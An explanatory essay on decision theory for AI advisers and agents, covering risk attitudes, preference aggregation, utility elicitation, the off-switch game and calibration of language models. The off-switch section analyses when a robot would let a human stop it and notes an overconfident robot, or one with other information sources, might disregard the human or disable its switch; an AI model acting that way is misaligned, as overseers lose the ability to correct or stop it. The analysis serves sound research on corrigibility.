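Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán describe two models for AI agents that act for people. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, developers fix the risk attitude or set limits on it, and the user chooses a tool from a menu, as employees choose a pension fund. The proxy model suits an assistant that sends emails in the user's name, because recipients will attribute its decisions to her. The tool model suits an investment product, where the customer mostly cares about the result.

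A user controls a proxy by fitting it to her own preferences, so she can predict what it will do only as well as she knows them. If she uses a tool instead, her control comes from choosing which one to use, and she can predict what it will do from its record. For example, the developers of a travel assistant could publish the percentage of flights its users missed and their average time in airports. Such records are harder to compile for proxies because each one behaves differently.

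The proxy and tool models also divide responsibility differently. The better a proxy fits its user, the more reason there is to treat its choices as hers. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, think courts might then hold developers less liable, but developers would still be morally responsible for helping reckless people take risks more effectively. With a tool, developers are responsible for the limits they set and for reporting how it performs, while the user is partly responsible for making an informed choice from the menu. A company that deploys a system can also be responsible. For example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy.

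Nobody should bear responsibility without a real chance to control what happens. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled an automatic braking system that the test driver says she thought was working. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this case that a user who has to approve an agent's plan at the last second has not really endorsed it.

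Thoma sees a problem even when users and designers share responsibility. If self-driving cars are risk neutral because that saves the most lives across the fleet, a passenger may have to answer for a gamble she would never have taken. If the cars copy cautious passengers, the designers may have to answer for the additional deaths. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe one compromise, a proxy that follows its user's risk attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. This limits recklessness but does not remove Thoma's problem, because the cautious passenger and the risk-neutral designer are both reasonable.

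### Taking risks for a patient

A doctor who chooses for a patient faces a similar question. Suppose one treatment will certainly shorten her life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does no harm. The second shortens it by 1.8 years on average, but a patient who values every year equally might still prefer the first. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), also by Thoma, sets out three views of what the doctor should do. On the permissive view, the doctor may apply any reasonable risk attitude, including the doctor's own. On the required view, morality fixes one attitude for everybody, such as risk neutrality. On the deferential view, the doctor should follow the patient's attitude.

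Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. Doctors already defer to patients about how bad each outcome would be, both to respect their autonomy and because patients' preferences are a good guide to their well-being. Makins argues that both reasons also apply to risk. If a patient dislikes her own attitude, for example because she always plays safe and wishes she did not, he thinks her doctor should follow the attitude she endorses on reflection. An automated adviser that learned only from her past choices would instead base its advice on the caution she wants to overcome.

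If the patient's attitude is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of the car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution can also harm people. A client whose adviser avoids every risk loses the chance of something she values, even if she never learns what gains she missed. More recently, Buchak (2026) has argued that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several.

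Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis on regulating therapeutic uses of AI, argues that policymakers must defer to patients' risk attitudes when they know them. When they do not know them and the decision is rare, they may use their own judgement if few people are affected but must avoid risk if many are. When the decision recurs often, they must maximise expected utility.

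The caution about rare decisions that affect many people makes sense if one mistake would harm all of them together. The rule for frequent decisions has the same weakness as Thoma's argument, because a regulator may decide thousands of cases while each patient has only one. But software can easily question every patient, so its designers will often be able to find out each patient's risk attitude instead of relying on a rule for cases where it is unknown.

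### Combining the preferences of a group

Some decisions leave no room for individual advice. A hospital that installs a single alarm for a ward has to choose one threshold for everyone. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group's preferences must relate to those of its members. It makes three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and all members use the same probabilities.
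- The group's preferences satisfy the axioms too.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

U = Σ w_i · u_i,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Here u_i is the utility function of member i, and w_i is that member's weight.

Suppose a hospital needs one policy for two patients who each have a 0.2 probability of disease. The first patient's loss is 1 from unnecessary treatment and 10 from untreated disease, so treatment lowers her expected loss by 1.2. The second patient's losses are 1 and 2, so treatment raises his expected loss by 0.4. With equal weights, the hospital should treat both. But an analyst could multiply all the second patient's utilities by five without changing any of his own choices. Treatment would then raise his expected loss by 2, and waiting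 would give the lower total. Somebody therefore has to judge how one person's losses compare with another's, because Harsanyi's theorem does not determine this.

It also does not address people who reject expected utility. Suppose two clients value every dollar equally, but each prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. One policy gives each of them $40. Another gives $100 to one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Both clients prefer the first policy, although the second is certain to produce $20 more in total. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports several proofs that deferring to people's risk attitudes conflicts with other attractive principles for group decisions.

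Four years before Harsanyi, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a more pessimistic result about groups that know only how their members rank the options. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that every rule that meets these conditions makes one member a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

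Majority voting can give a group circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one doctor ranks surgery first, drugs second and waiting third. A second doctor ranks drugs first, waiting second and surgery third, and a third ranks waiting first, surgery second and drugs third. Two of the three prefer surgery to drugs, two prefer drugs to waiting, and two prefer waiting to surgery.

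Harsanyi avoids Arrow's conclusion because a weighted sum uses the strength of people's preferences, which Arrow's conditions exclude. In practice, an adviser that serves a group needs to learn how much each option matters to its members, not just which one they prefer.

Eckersley draws a different lesson from impossibility theorems. He relies mainly on results in population ethics, which show that no ranking of possible populations satisfies all of several principles that most people find compelling. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single definite objective. Besides the partial orderings discussed earlier, he considers a probability distribution over complete rankings, which would let a system treat each ranking as possibly correct.

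The theorems then put a lower limit on the system's uncertainty. If three principles cannot all be true, every ranking violates at least one of them, so the system cannot consistently give all three principles probabilities above two thirds. A system that keeps this uncertainty has a reason to consult people when the rankings disagree about an important choice. But the uncertainty does not resolve the disagreement. If the system has to act, someone must still choose the probabilities and decide how to compare the stakes under different rankings.

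### Preference training as a vote

Developers of language models combine people's preferences whenever they train a model on ratings from many people. Usually, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer one score so that the scores predict the comparisons as well as possible. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, and compare all pairs equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter choosing among three options in effect gives two points to a favourite, one to the next and none to the last.

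Suppose 100 raters judge advice for a patient with a 0.2 probability of disease. All of them assign a loss of 1 to treating a healthy patient. Sixty assign a loss of 2 to leaving the disease untreated and so prefer waiting, while the other 40 assign it a loss of 10 and prefer treatment. If the raters vote between the two options, waiting wins by 60 to 40. But if losses can be compared across raters, waiting has a total expected loss of 104 and treatment only 80, because the minority has much more at stake.

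Now the developer adds an answer recommending an older drug that is twice as unpleasant for healthy patients. The 60 raters rank it last, and the 40 rank it between treatment and waiting. Treatment now gets 140 points, waiting 120 and the older drug 40, so the model learns to recommend treatment, even though no rater has changed their mind about treatment or waiting. This violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and it lets a developer change the advice by choosing which other answers to include.

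Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 falsely ranked treatment below the older drug, waiting would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model learn a range of possible scores for each answer. The developer could then treat a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement. This would reveal that people disagree about treatment, but the adviser would still have to ask a particular patient to find out which group she belongs to.

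### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues that aligning AI systems means holding them to standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than satisfying the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. It rejects preferences as the target because they leave out much of what people mean by their values, and because expected utility theory gives no way to tell which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that everyone with a stake in a role negotiate the standards for it.

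Human professions already govern advice partly through norms. A good doctor explains the options, keeps confidences and won't prescribe a dangerous drug just because a patient wants it. A decision analyst can treat these norms as limits on what an adviser may recommend. Norms can also settle who the decision maker is. Informed consent gives the choice of treatment to the patient rather than the hospital, though rules about infectious disease also give some weight to her neighbours' interests.

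The analyst has more reason to object if role norms are meant to replace trade-offs. A duty to take reasonable care is consistent with thresholds of both 0.058 and 0.091, which give opposite advice for a patient with a 0.07 probability of disease. Any more exact standard would include a judgement about how bad each error is, and it would be better to state that judgement openly. Negotiating the standard does not avoid the problem of combining preferences either, because the negotiators will want different things.

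Patients, doctors and insurers may still find it easier to agree on a diagnostic adviser's role than on a threshold. They could agree that the adviser must disclose its threshold, count harm to other people, and let each patient set her own threshold between 0.03 and 0.4. The patient with losses of 1 and 10 could then choose 0.091, and the one with losses of 1 and 2 could choose 0.333, without either having to persuade the other.

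## Uncertainty about what the person wants

An adviser may know whose preferences should count without knowing what they are. A new patient may not have said how much worse a missed disease would be for her than a needless treatment, and she may never have thought about it. Decision analysts treat her utility function as an uncertain quantity, like her diagnosis. They first look for advice that suits every utility function she might have. If there is none, they can limit the damage from a wrong guess, or work out whether asking her a question is worth her time.

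### Advice that suits everyone

Suppose investment A pays $50 or $70 with equal probability, and investment B pays $40 or $60 with equal probability. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, so the adviser doesn't need to know how the client feels about risk. Write F_A(x) for the probability that A pays x or less. A has first-order stochastic dominance over B if

F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every amount x,

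with a strict inequality for at least one x. In other words, whatever amount the client names, A is at least as likely as B to pay more than that. A can still turn out worse. If separate coins decide the two investments, A may pay 50 while B pays 60.

Second-order stochastic dominance covers more cases but requires the client to be risk averse. A dominates B in this sense if, for every x,

∫ F_A(t) dt ≤ ∫ F_B(t) dt,

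where both integrals run up to x, again with a strict inequality somewhere. Each integral equals the average amount by which the investment falls short of a target of x. Compare an even chance of 40 or 60 with an even chance of 20 or 80. Both pay 50 on average. Against a target of 60, the narrower gamble falls short by 10 on average and the wider one by 20. Against a target of 80, both fall short by 30. The narrower gamble does no worse for any target, so every risk-averse person should prefer it.

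The same result follows from building the wider gamble out of the narrower one. When the narrower gamble pays 40, the client trades it for a one-third chance of 80 and a two-thirds chance of 20, and when it pays 60, she trades it for a two-thirds chance of 80 and a one-third chance of 20. Neither trade changes the average, and together they produce an even chance of 20 or 80. A risk-averse client would refuse both trades, however mild her aversion.

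In many hard choices, no option dominates. Dominance doesn't help the client from the earlier example, who could take a sure 42 or an even chance of 100 or nothing, because a risk-neutral client would gamble and a very cautious one would take the 42.

Dominance can also settle some choices between several objectives. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, assume that an adviser knows how a person scores each objective but not the trade-off weights. If the person's utility is a weighted sum, an option with a higher average score on every objective is better whatever the weights. If it isn't a weighted sum, the option with the higher averages can be worse. Suppose a patient's utility is the product of her scores for relief and speed of recovery, because neither is any use to her without the other. One treatment has an even chance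 of scoring 1 on relief and 0 on recovery, or the reverse. A second has a 1/4 chance of each of those results and a 1/2 chance of scoring 1/3 on both objectives. The first has the higher average on each objective, 0.5 against about 0.42, but its expected utility is 0 and the second's is 1/18.

Ha and Haddawy prove that the shortcut is also safe for a wider class of utility functions if the results on different objectives are statistically independent under each treatment. They propose a holiday planner that first discards the dominated trips and shows the user the rest. If too many remain, it asks about the trade-off most likely to eliminate more.

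### Minimax regret

When no option dominates, an adviser can still limit how wrong its advice could be. For a utility function u, the regret of option a is the expected utility that the person loses by taking a instead of her best option b:

regret(a, u) = max_b EU(b, u) − EU(a, u).

The minimax regret rule is to find each option's largest regret across all the utility functions the person might have, and recommend the option for which it is smallest.

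Suppose an adviser knows that a needless treatment gives the patient a loss of 1 and that a missed disease gives her a loss somewhere between 2 and 10. Her probability of disease is 0.2, so treating has an expected loss of 0.8, and not treating has an expected loss between 0.4 and 2. The expected loss from treating is therefore at most 0.4 higher than that of the better choice, and the expected loss from not treating is at most 1.2 higher. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smaller maximum, so it recommends treatment, and it would do so whenever the top of the range was above 6.

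The rule also helps an adviser decide when to stop asking questions. An adviser that has reduced the largest regret to 0.01, for example, can stop with a guarantee that its advice is at most 0.01 worse than the best option under any utility function still in the set. Wang and Boutilier compare ways of choosing questions that reduce the largest regret as quickly as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, applies the rule to products with many possible configurations, where describing a full set of preferences would be burdensome.

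The guarantee's value depends on which utility functions are included in the set. If one patient in a thousand loses 10 from a missed disease and all the others lose 2, the rule still recommends treating a patient whose type is unknown, although treatment is wrong for nearly everyone. Somebody has to decide which utility functions are too implausible to include, and an analyst who is willing to make that judgement can usually also say how likely the others are.

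### What an answer is worth

Suppose an adviser has two options to recommend, A and B, and knows from earlier users that people fall into two types.

| | Probability | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |

Minimax regret ranks A and B equally, because each could leave the user 8 worse off than the other would. Adding a third option worth 0 to type 1 and 12 to type 2 would make B the minimax-regret choice, even though no user's preference between A and B would have changed. When the probabilities are used, A is the better recommendation, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 for B.

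If the adviser asks which type the user is and gets a truthful answer, it can recommend A to type 1 and B to type 2. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the answer is worth 3.2. The value of a medical test is calculated the same way, except that here the question reveals the user's preferences. The adviser should ask if the trouble of answering reduces the value to the user by less than 3.2.

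Answers, like test results, can be wrong. If each type gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected value of asking and following the answer is 9.2 − 8e. Asking is worth 1.6 at an error rate of 20% and nothing at 40% or more, because the adviser then does at least as well by recommending A to everybody.

The value of asking what a person wants also depends on the facts. Suppose a patient is equally likely to assign a loss of 10 or 2 to a missed disease, and assigns a loss of 1 to a needless treatment. If the probability of disease is 0.2, treating without asking has an expected loss of 0.8, and asking first lowers this to 0.6. If the probability is 0.5, treatment is the better choice for either kind of patient, so asking does not reduce the expected loss. An adviser that reads the scan first may therefore not need to ask the patient.

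These sums make sense only if 10 for one type and 8 for the other are measured on the same scale. A hospital has the same problem when it adds up the utilities of different patients. Multiplying all of type 2's utilities by five would change none of that type's choices, but it would raise B's expected value to 17.2, and the adviser would recommend B to everyone. Boutilier (2003) shows that the result of averaging over possible utility functions depends in this way on how the analyst represents them, and looks for conditions under which the average makes sense. Minimax regret has the same weakness because it compares the regrets of different types.

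The problem arises even with only one user, because the adviser is averaging over the people she might turn out to be. The usual solution is to choose two outcomes and assume that each has the same utility for every type of user. In medicine, analysts often give full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0 for everyone, which assumes that the gap between them matters as much to one patient as to another. Using money instead assumes that a dollar matters as much to a poor user as to a rich one. Either assumption may be reasonable, but the user's answers cannot confirm it.

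### Choosing the questions

Real utility functions have too many parts to ask about them all. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studies pregnant women deciding whether to test for Down's syndrome. The tests increase the risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with the condition. The paper's model has 108 outcomes, and the traditional method is to ask the woman about each one repeatedly, varying the risk in a hypothetical gamble until she changes her answer. To avoid long interviews, clinics often apply one utility function to everybody, which led to the recommendation that all women over 35 be tested.

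Chajewska and colleagues start instead with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from women whose preferences researchers have already recorded. Their program then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution. Only the average utility of each outcome matters for this, because expected utility is a weighted sum of those utilities.
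2. It estimates how much the woman would lose on average by following that strategy instead of the best one for her. If the loss is below a set limit, it stops and recommends the strategy.
3. Otherwise it finds the question with the highest value of information. Each question asks whether she would prefer a certain outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, at a stated probability.
4. It updates the distribution with her answer and starts again.

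They tested the program on the recorded utilities of 51 women, each time estimating the distribution from four fifths of them and testing on the rest. With a loose limit, the program stopped after an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and with a stricter one, after 5.9 to 9. The questions were also easier than usual, because the stated probabilities were mostly far from the point where the woman would have found the two alternatives equally good.

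Under the loose limit, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. A loss of 0.01 is as bad as a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. But one woman's loss was 0.28. The stricter limit reduced the largest loss to 0.087, which seems well worth a few more questions in a decision of this kind. The test treated the recorded utilities as correct, so it provides little evidence of how well the program would work for women who answer inconsistently, as many do.

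Choosing the best single question at each step can also end an interview too soon. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, but the system does not know which two she prefers. It can recommend an even chance of any two neighbours, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. Before any questions, a gamble on two neighbours is worth 0.35. If the user says that she likes a particular outcome, the best gamble is worth 0.725, which is still less than 0.75. No single answer can change the recommendation, so a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing and recommends the safe outcome. Yet two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95. Boutilier deducts only 0.02 per question,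 so they are well worth asking.

Boutilier therefore treats the interview as one sequential decision. At each step the system can recommend something or ask another question, and each question carries a penalty and a chance of a mistaken answer. The software works out in advance what to do for a wide range of possible beliefs about the user. An exact solution is hard to calculate, and his early version used crude approximations that often made it loop or ask nonsensical questions.

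### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Software that acts for people has to decide whether to act, ask first, or leave them alone. In 1999 Eric Horvitz published a rule for this decision and illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could offer to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted the service, then compared the expected utility of the three options.

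Suppose a user wants a service with probability p. The loss is 5 if the program does nothing when she wants the service, 10 if it acts when she does not, and 1 if it asks in either case. The expected loss is then 5p for doing nothing, 10(1 − p) for acting, and 1 for asking, so the program should do nothing if p is below 0.2, act if p is above 0.9, and ask in between. These thresholds have the same form as Pauker and Kassirer's for testing a patient, with the question in place of the test. If the user is busy and a question carries a loss of 3, the program should ask only when p is between 0.6 and 0.7. This method requires the program to know all three losses, and an adviser that lacks one may have to refuse to decide.

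Preferences can also change after the adviser has learned them. Agostino Capponi and colleagues model a robo-adviser, software that manages a client's investments. The client's risk aversion changes with her circumstances, the markets and the economy, and the robo-adviser learns her current attitude only when it asks. If it asks rarely, it invests according to an outdated answer. But her answers also reflect behavioural biases, such as a tendency to become too cautious after prices fall, so frequent asking brings more of those biases into the portfolio. The best frequency balances this bias against the risk of using outdated answers.

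Capponi and colleagues also argue that the client's returns improve if the robo-adviser counteracts her tendency to sell shares in a recession. That is good advice if she is overreacting to the news, but worse if she has become more cautious because a recession puts her job at risk. She may give the same answer about risk in either case, so the robo-adviser would have to ask why her answer has changed.

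### GUIDE

Language models can ask questions in ordinary words and interpret the replies, but a model that conducts the whole interview keeps no explicit record of how uncertain it is about the user. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with the older methods. It keeps 200 candidate sets of trade-off weights for the user, each with a probability. When the user answers a question, GUIDE raises the probabilities of the sets that fit the answer and lowers the others. The language model words the questions and converts free-form remarks, such as one about liking volatile shares, into evidence about the weights.

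GUIDE can ask a user to choose between two portfolios or to say which of two objectives matters more. It can also ask for rules, including absolute ones that disqualify a portfolio. Early in the conversation it proposes objectives the user has not mentioned, because people forget many of their own. The starting probabilities come from a survey of American investors, and a developer can inspect and edit each rule that the software derives from the survey.

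In the tests, GUIDE and several rival systems recommended one of 75 portfolios to each of five simulated investors, including a young risk-taker and a cautious retiree. A language model played each investor according to a hidden utility function. Over 50 runs, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL, began at 0.678 and 0.651. After five questions, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than either system's.

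Part of the gap may come from the language models, since GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 and the two earlier systems used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Comparing versions of GUIDE with each other avoids this problem. Those without the survey data or the search for new objectives began with an average regret above 0.44, so these features seem to explain much of the early advantage. The results were closer against language models that conducted the interview alone. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the other three.

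More questions did not always help. For the young risk-taker and the retiree, GUIDE's regret fell quickly and then fluctuated, while a version restricted to choices between two portfolios improved more steadily and ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to late questions of a type that had not been used recently, which appeared informative but disturbed an already good estimate. GUIDE's scoring method may also contribute, because it favors questions that reduce uncertainty about the ranking of all the portfolios. It therefore gives some value to learning which of two poor portfolios is worse. Chajewska and colleagues would give that information no value, because they score a question only by how much it improves the final choice.

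The investors in the tests were simulated. Their preferences were fixed and took the form of a weighted sum of a portfolio's features, much like the utility functions GUIDE assumes, so the tests measure how fast GUIDE finds the kind of preferences it was designed to find. It would be harder to find the preferences of people who contradict themselves or whose objectives can't be combined as a weighted sum.

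### The off-switch game

An adviser can also learn what a person wants by proposing an action and letting her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

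Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −12 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the human knows which case she is in, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −12, so waiting has a value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her decision is therefore worth 4.8 to the robot. In general, write U for the action's value to her and π(U) for the probability that she allows it. The gain from waiting is

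Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ, the robot's incentive to let the human switch it off, is never negative if the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones. It is positive if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. As they point out, the reasoning is the same as for the value of information, which is never negative when the information is free. A robot that maximises the human's utility then has no reason to disable its off switch, and nobody has to program it to obey.

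The result depends on her decision carrying information. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. To cover cases between perfect and random decisions, suppose she decides wrongly with probability e. The table compares a robot that assigns a 0.6 probability to the action being good with one that assigns 0.95.

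| | Robot 60% confident | Robot 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Wait, human never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | 4.92 | 8.49 |
| Wait, human wrong 30% of the time | 2.76 | 6.47 |
| Wait, human wrong 50% of the time | 0.6 | 4.45 |

The less confident robot should wait unless the human is wrong more than 44% of the time. The limit for the more confident robot is about 6%. A completely certain robot should wait only for a human who never makes mistakes.

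People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 8% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.9. When the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

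Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how sharply her approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and, loosely, with her reliability. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it for reasons unrelated to U.

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about where to go and a passenger who cannot judge its driving, so it should not offer her an off switch. The same reasoning is worrying in an overconfident robot, which will disregard a human who is right. Designers cannot solve this problem by making every robot doubtful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more doubt gave it a stronger reason to wait for the human's decision but reduced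 the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that this decision is the robot's only source of information about the human's utility. A robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rework the game so that the robot learns from the human's stated preferences. They prove that if she sometimes errs, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility, which a learned model that gives a single best estimate does not do. They also show that forcing someone to choose between options she cannot compare makes her look unreliable, since she may choose differently the next time. A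 robot trained on such choices would have less reason to defer to her. Letting people answer that they cannot compare the options would avoid misjudging their reliability in this way.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no success at the robot's task could outweigh an order to stop. This gives up continuity, the third axiom behind expected utility, but the robot no longer needs to judge whether the human is reliable. It would therefore also stop if a toddler told it to, unless its designers first decide whose orders count.

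### Preferences that the questions create

All these methods assume that the user has a utility function before the first question. Psychologists have good evidence against this. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, about $3.95. Many people chose the safer bet but then demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. No single ranking of the bets fits both answers. An adviser would recommend the safer bet if it asked people to choose, but the riskier one if it asked them for prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the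 form of the question helps determine the preference.

Medical interviews have the same problem. Chajewska and colleagues note that different methods of measuring utility give very different results for the same person, and that the order of the probabilities in a series of gambles affects her final answer. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help, because a program that keeps using one format may assign a very high probability to a number that the format itself produced. Its estimated loss would then fall below the limit, and it would stop and give advice that another format would have reversed.

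Decision analysts can reply that they do not need the person's true utility function, if she has one. Phillips calls a model requisite when its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem. One sign of this, according to his *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, is that working on the model no longer gives the participants new intuitions. Another is that the decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. Robb Wilmot, who ran the British computer company ICL, once asked Phillips to help him revisit a model for allocating £200 million of development money. Wilmot changed one assumption after another and looked at the results. Eventually he said that Phillips could close the computer because he now knew what to do, but Phillips never found out what he had decided.

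On this view, part of the analyst's job is to help people form their preferences, so it is not a failure if those preferences take shape during the analysis. The remaining doubt matters only if it affects the choice. Suppose a patient's answers to one set of questions imply that a missed disease is 8 times as bad for her as a needless treatment, and her answers to another set imply 15 times. The probability of disease above which she should choose treatment is then either 0.111 or 0.063. If her probability is 0.2, treatment is the better choice under both thresholds, and nobody has to discover which is right. If it is 0.1, treatment is better only under the second threshold, so the model is not yet requisite.

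Relief from unease is a riskier test for software than for Phillips, because a chatbot that sounds confident may end a patient's doubts without resolving them, and she has no colleagues in the room to object. A safer test is to ask about the same trade-off in two different ways and see whether the recommendation stays the same. If it doesn't, the adviser can show the patient at 0.1 that her answers imply both 8 and 15, and let her decide which she would rather act on.

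## Uncertainty about outcomes

A patient who has decided how bad each error would be still needs a sound probability to compare with her threshold. An adviser may state probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. It may also favour an option only because it overestimated that option's value. Sometimes the evidence does not support any single probability.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

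An adviser is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, 20% of the patients it rates at 0.2 have the disease. A calibrated adviser can still be uninformative. If 20% of a clinic's patients are sick, an adviser that reports 0.2 for every patient is perfectly calibrated but does not help the clinic decide whom to treat.

Statisticians use "discrimination" to mean the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. They usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so an adviser could halve all its probabilities without changing its score.

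A predictor can miss fewer cases without being better at distinguishing patients who will develop a condition from those who won't. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. Of the patients who later developed the complication, the model had rated fewer as low risk than the specialists had, but only because it rated fewer patients as low risk overall.

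A calibration error changes the advice only if it moves the probability across the patient's threshold. If the first patient's adviser reports 0.4 or 0.1 instead of 0.2, the probability is still above her threshold of 0.091, so she takes the treatment, as she should. If it reports 0.08, she declines a treatment she should take. The patient with losses of 1 and 2 has a threshold of 0.333, so a report of 0.08 still leads him to refuse the treatment, as he should, but a report of 0.4 leads him to accept it.

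Some prediction errors are large enough to change a decision. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that uses hospital records to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. Before its developers corrected the model, its average prediction was 0.213, although only about 6% of patients developed the disease. Suppose a patient with a true risk of 0.06 had received that average prediction, and that her loss would be 1 from unnecessary treatment and 10 from untreated disease. She would have accepted treatment, with an expected loss of 0.94, when declining it would have had an expected loss of 0.6.

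Correcting the probabilities can also make decisions worse. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* used language models to predict sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia, and found that their raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. A standard correction called Platt calibration brought the probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies. But it squeezed them into a narrow range, which can leave most patients on the same side of a threshold. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, the corrected probabilities had a lower average net benefit over the relevant thresholds than the uncorrected ones. Another method, beta calibration, gave the best results overall.

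### How well language models state probabilities

Developers of language models rarely publish figures on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did, and it showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

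Independent tests give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four answers and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

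However, the Brier score combines calibration with knowledge. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns its answers a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, worse than the guesser. For rare events, a good score can be almost meaningless. The corrected diabetes model scored 0.054, and assigning everyone a probability of 0.06 would have scored about 0.056.

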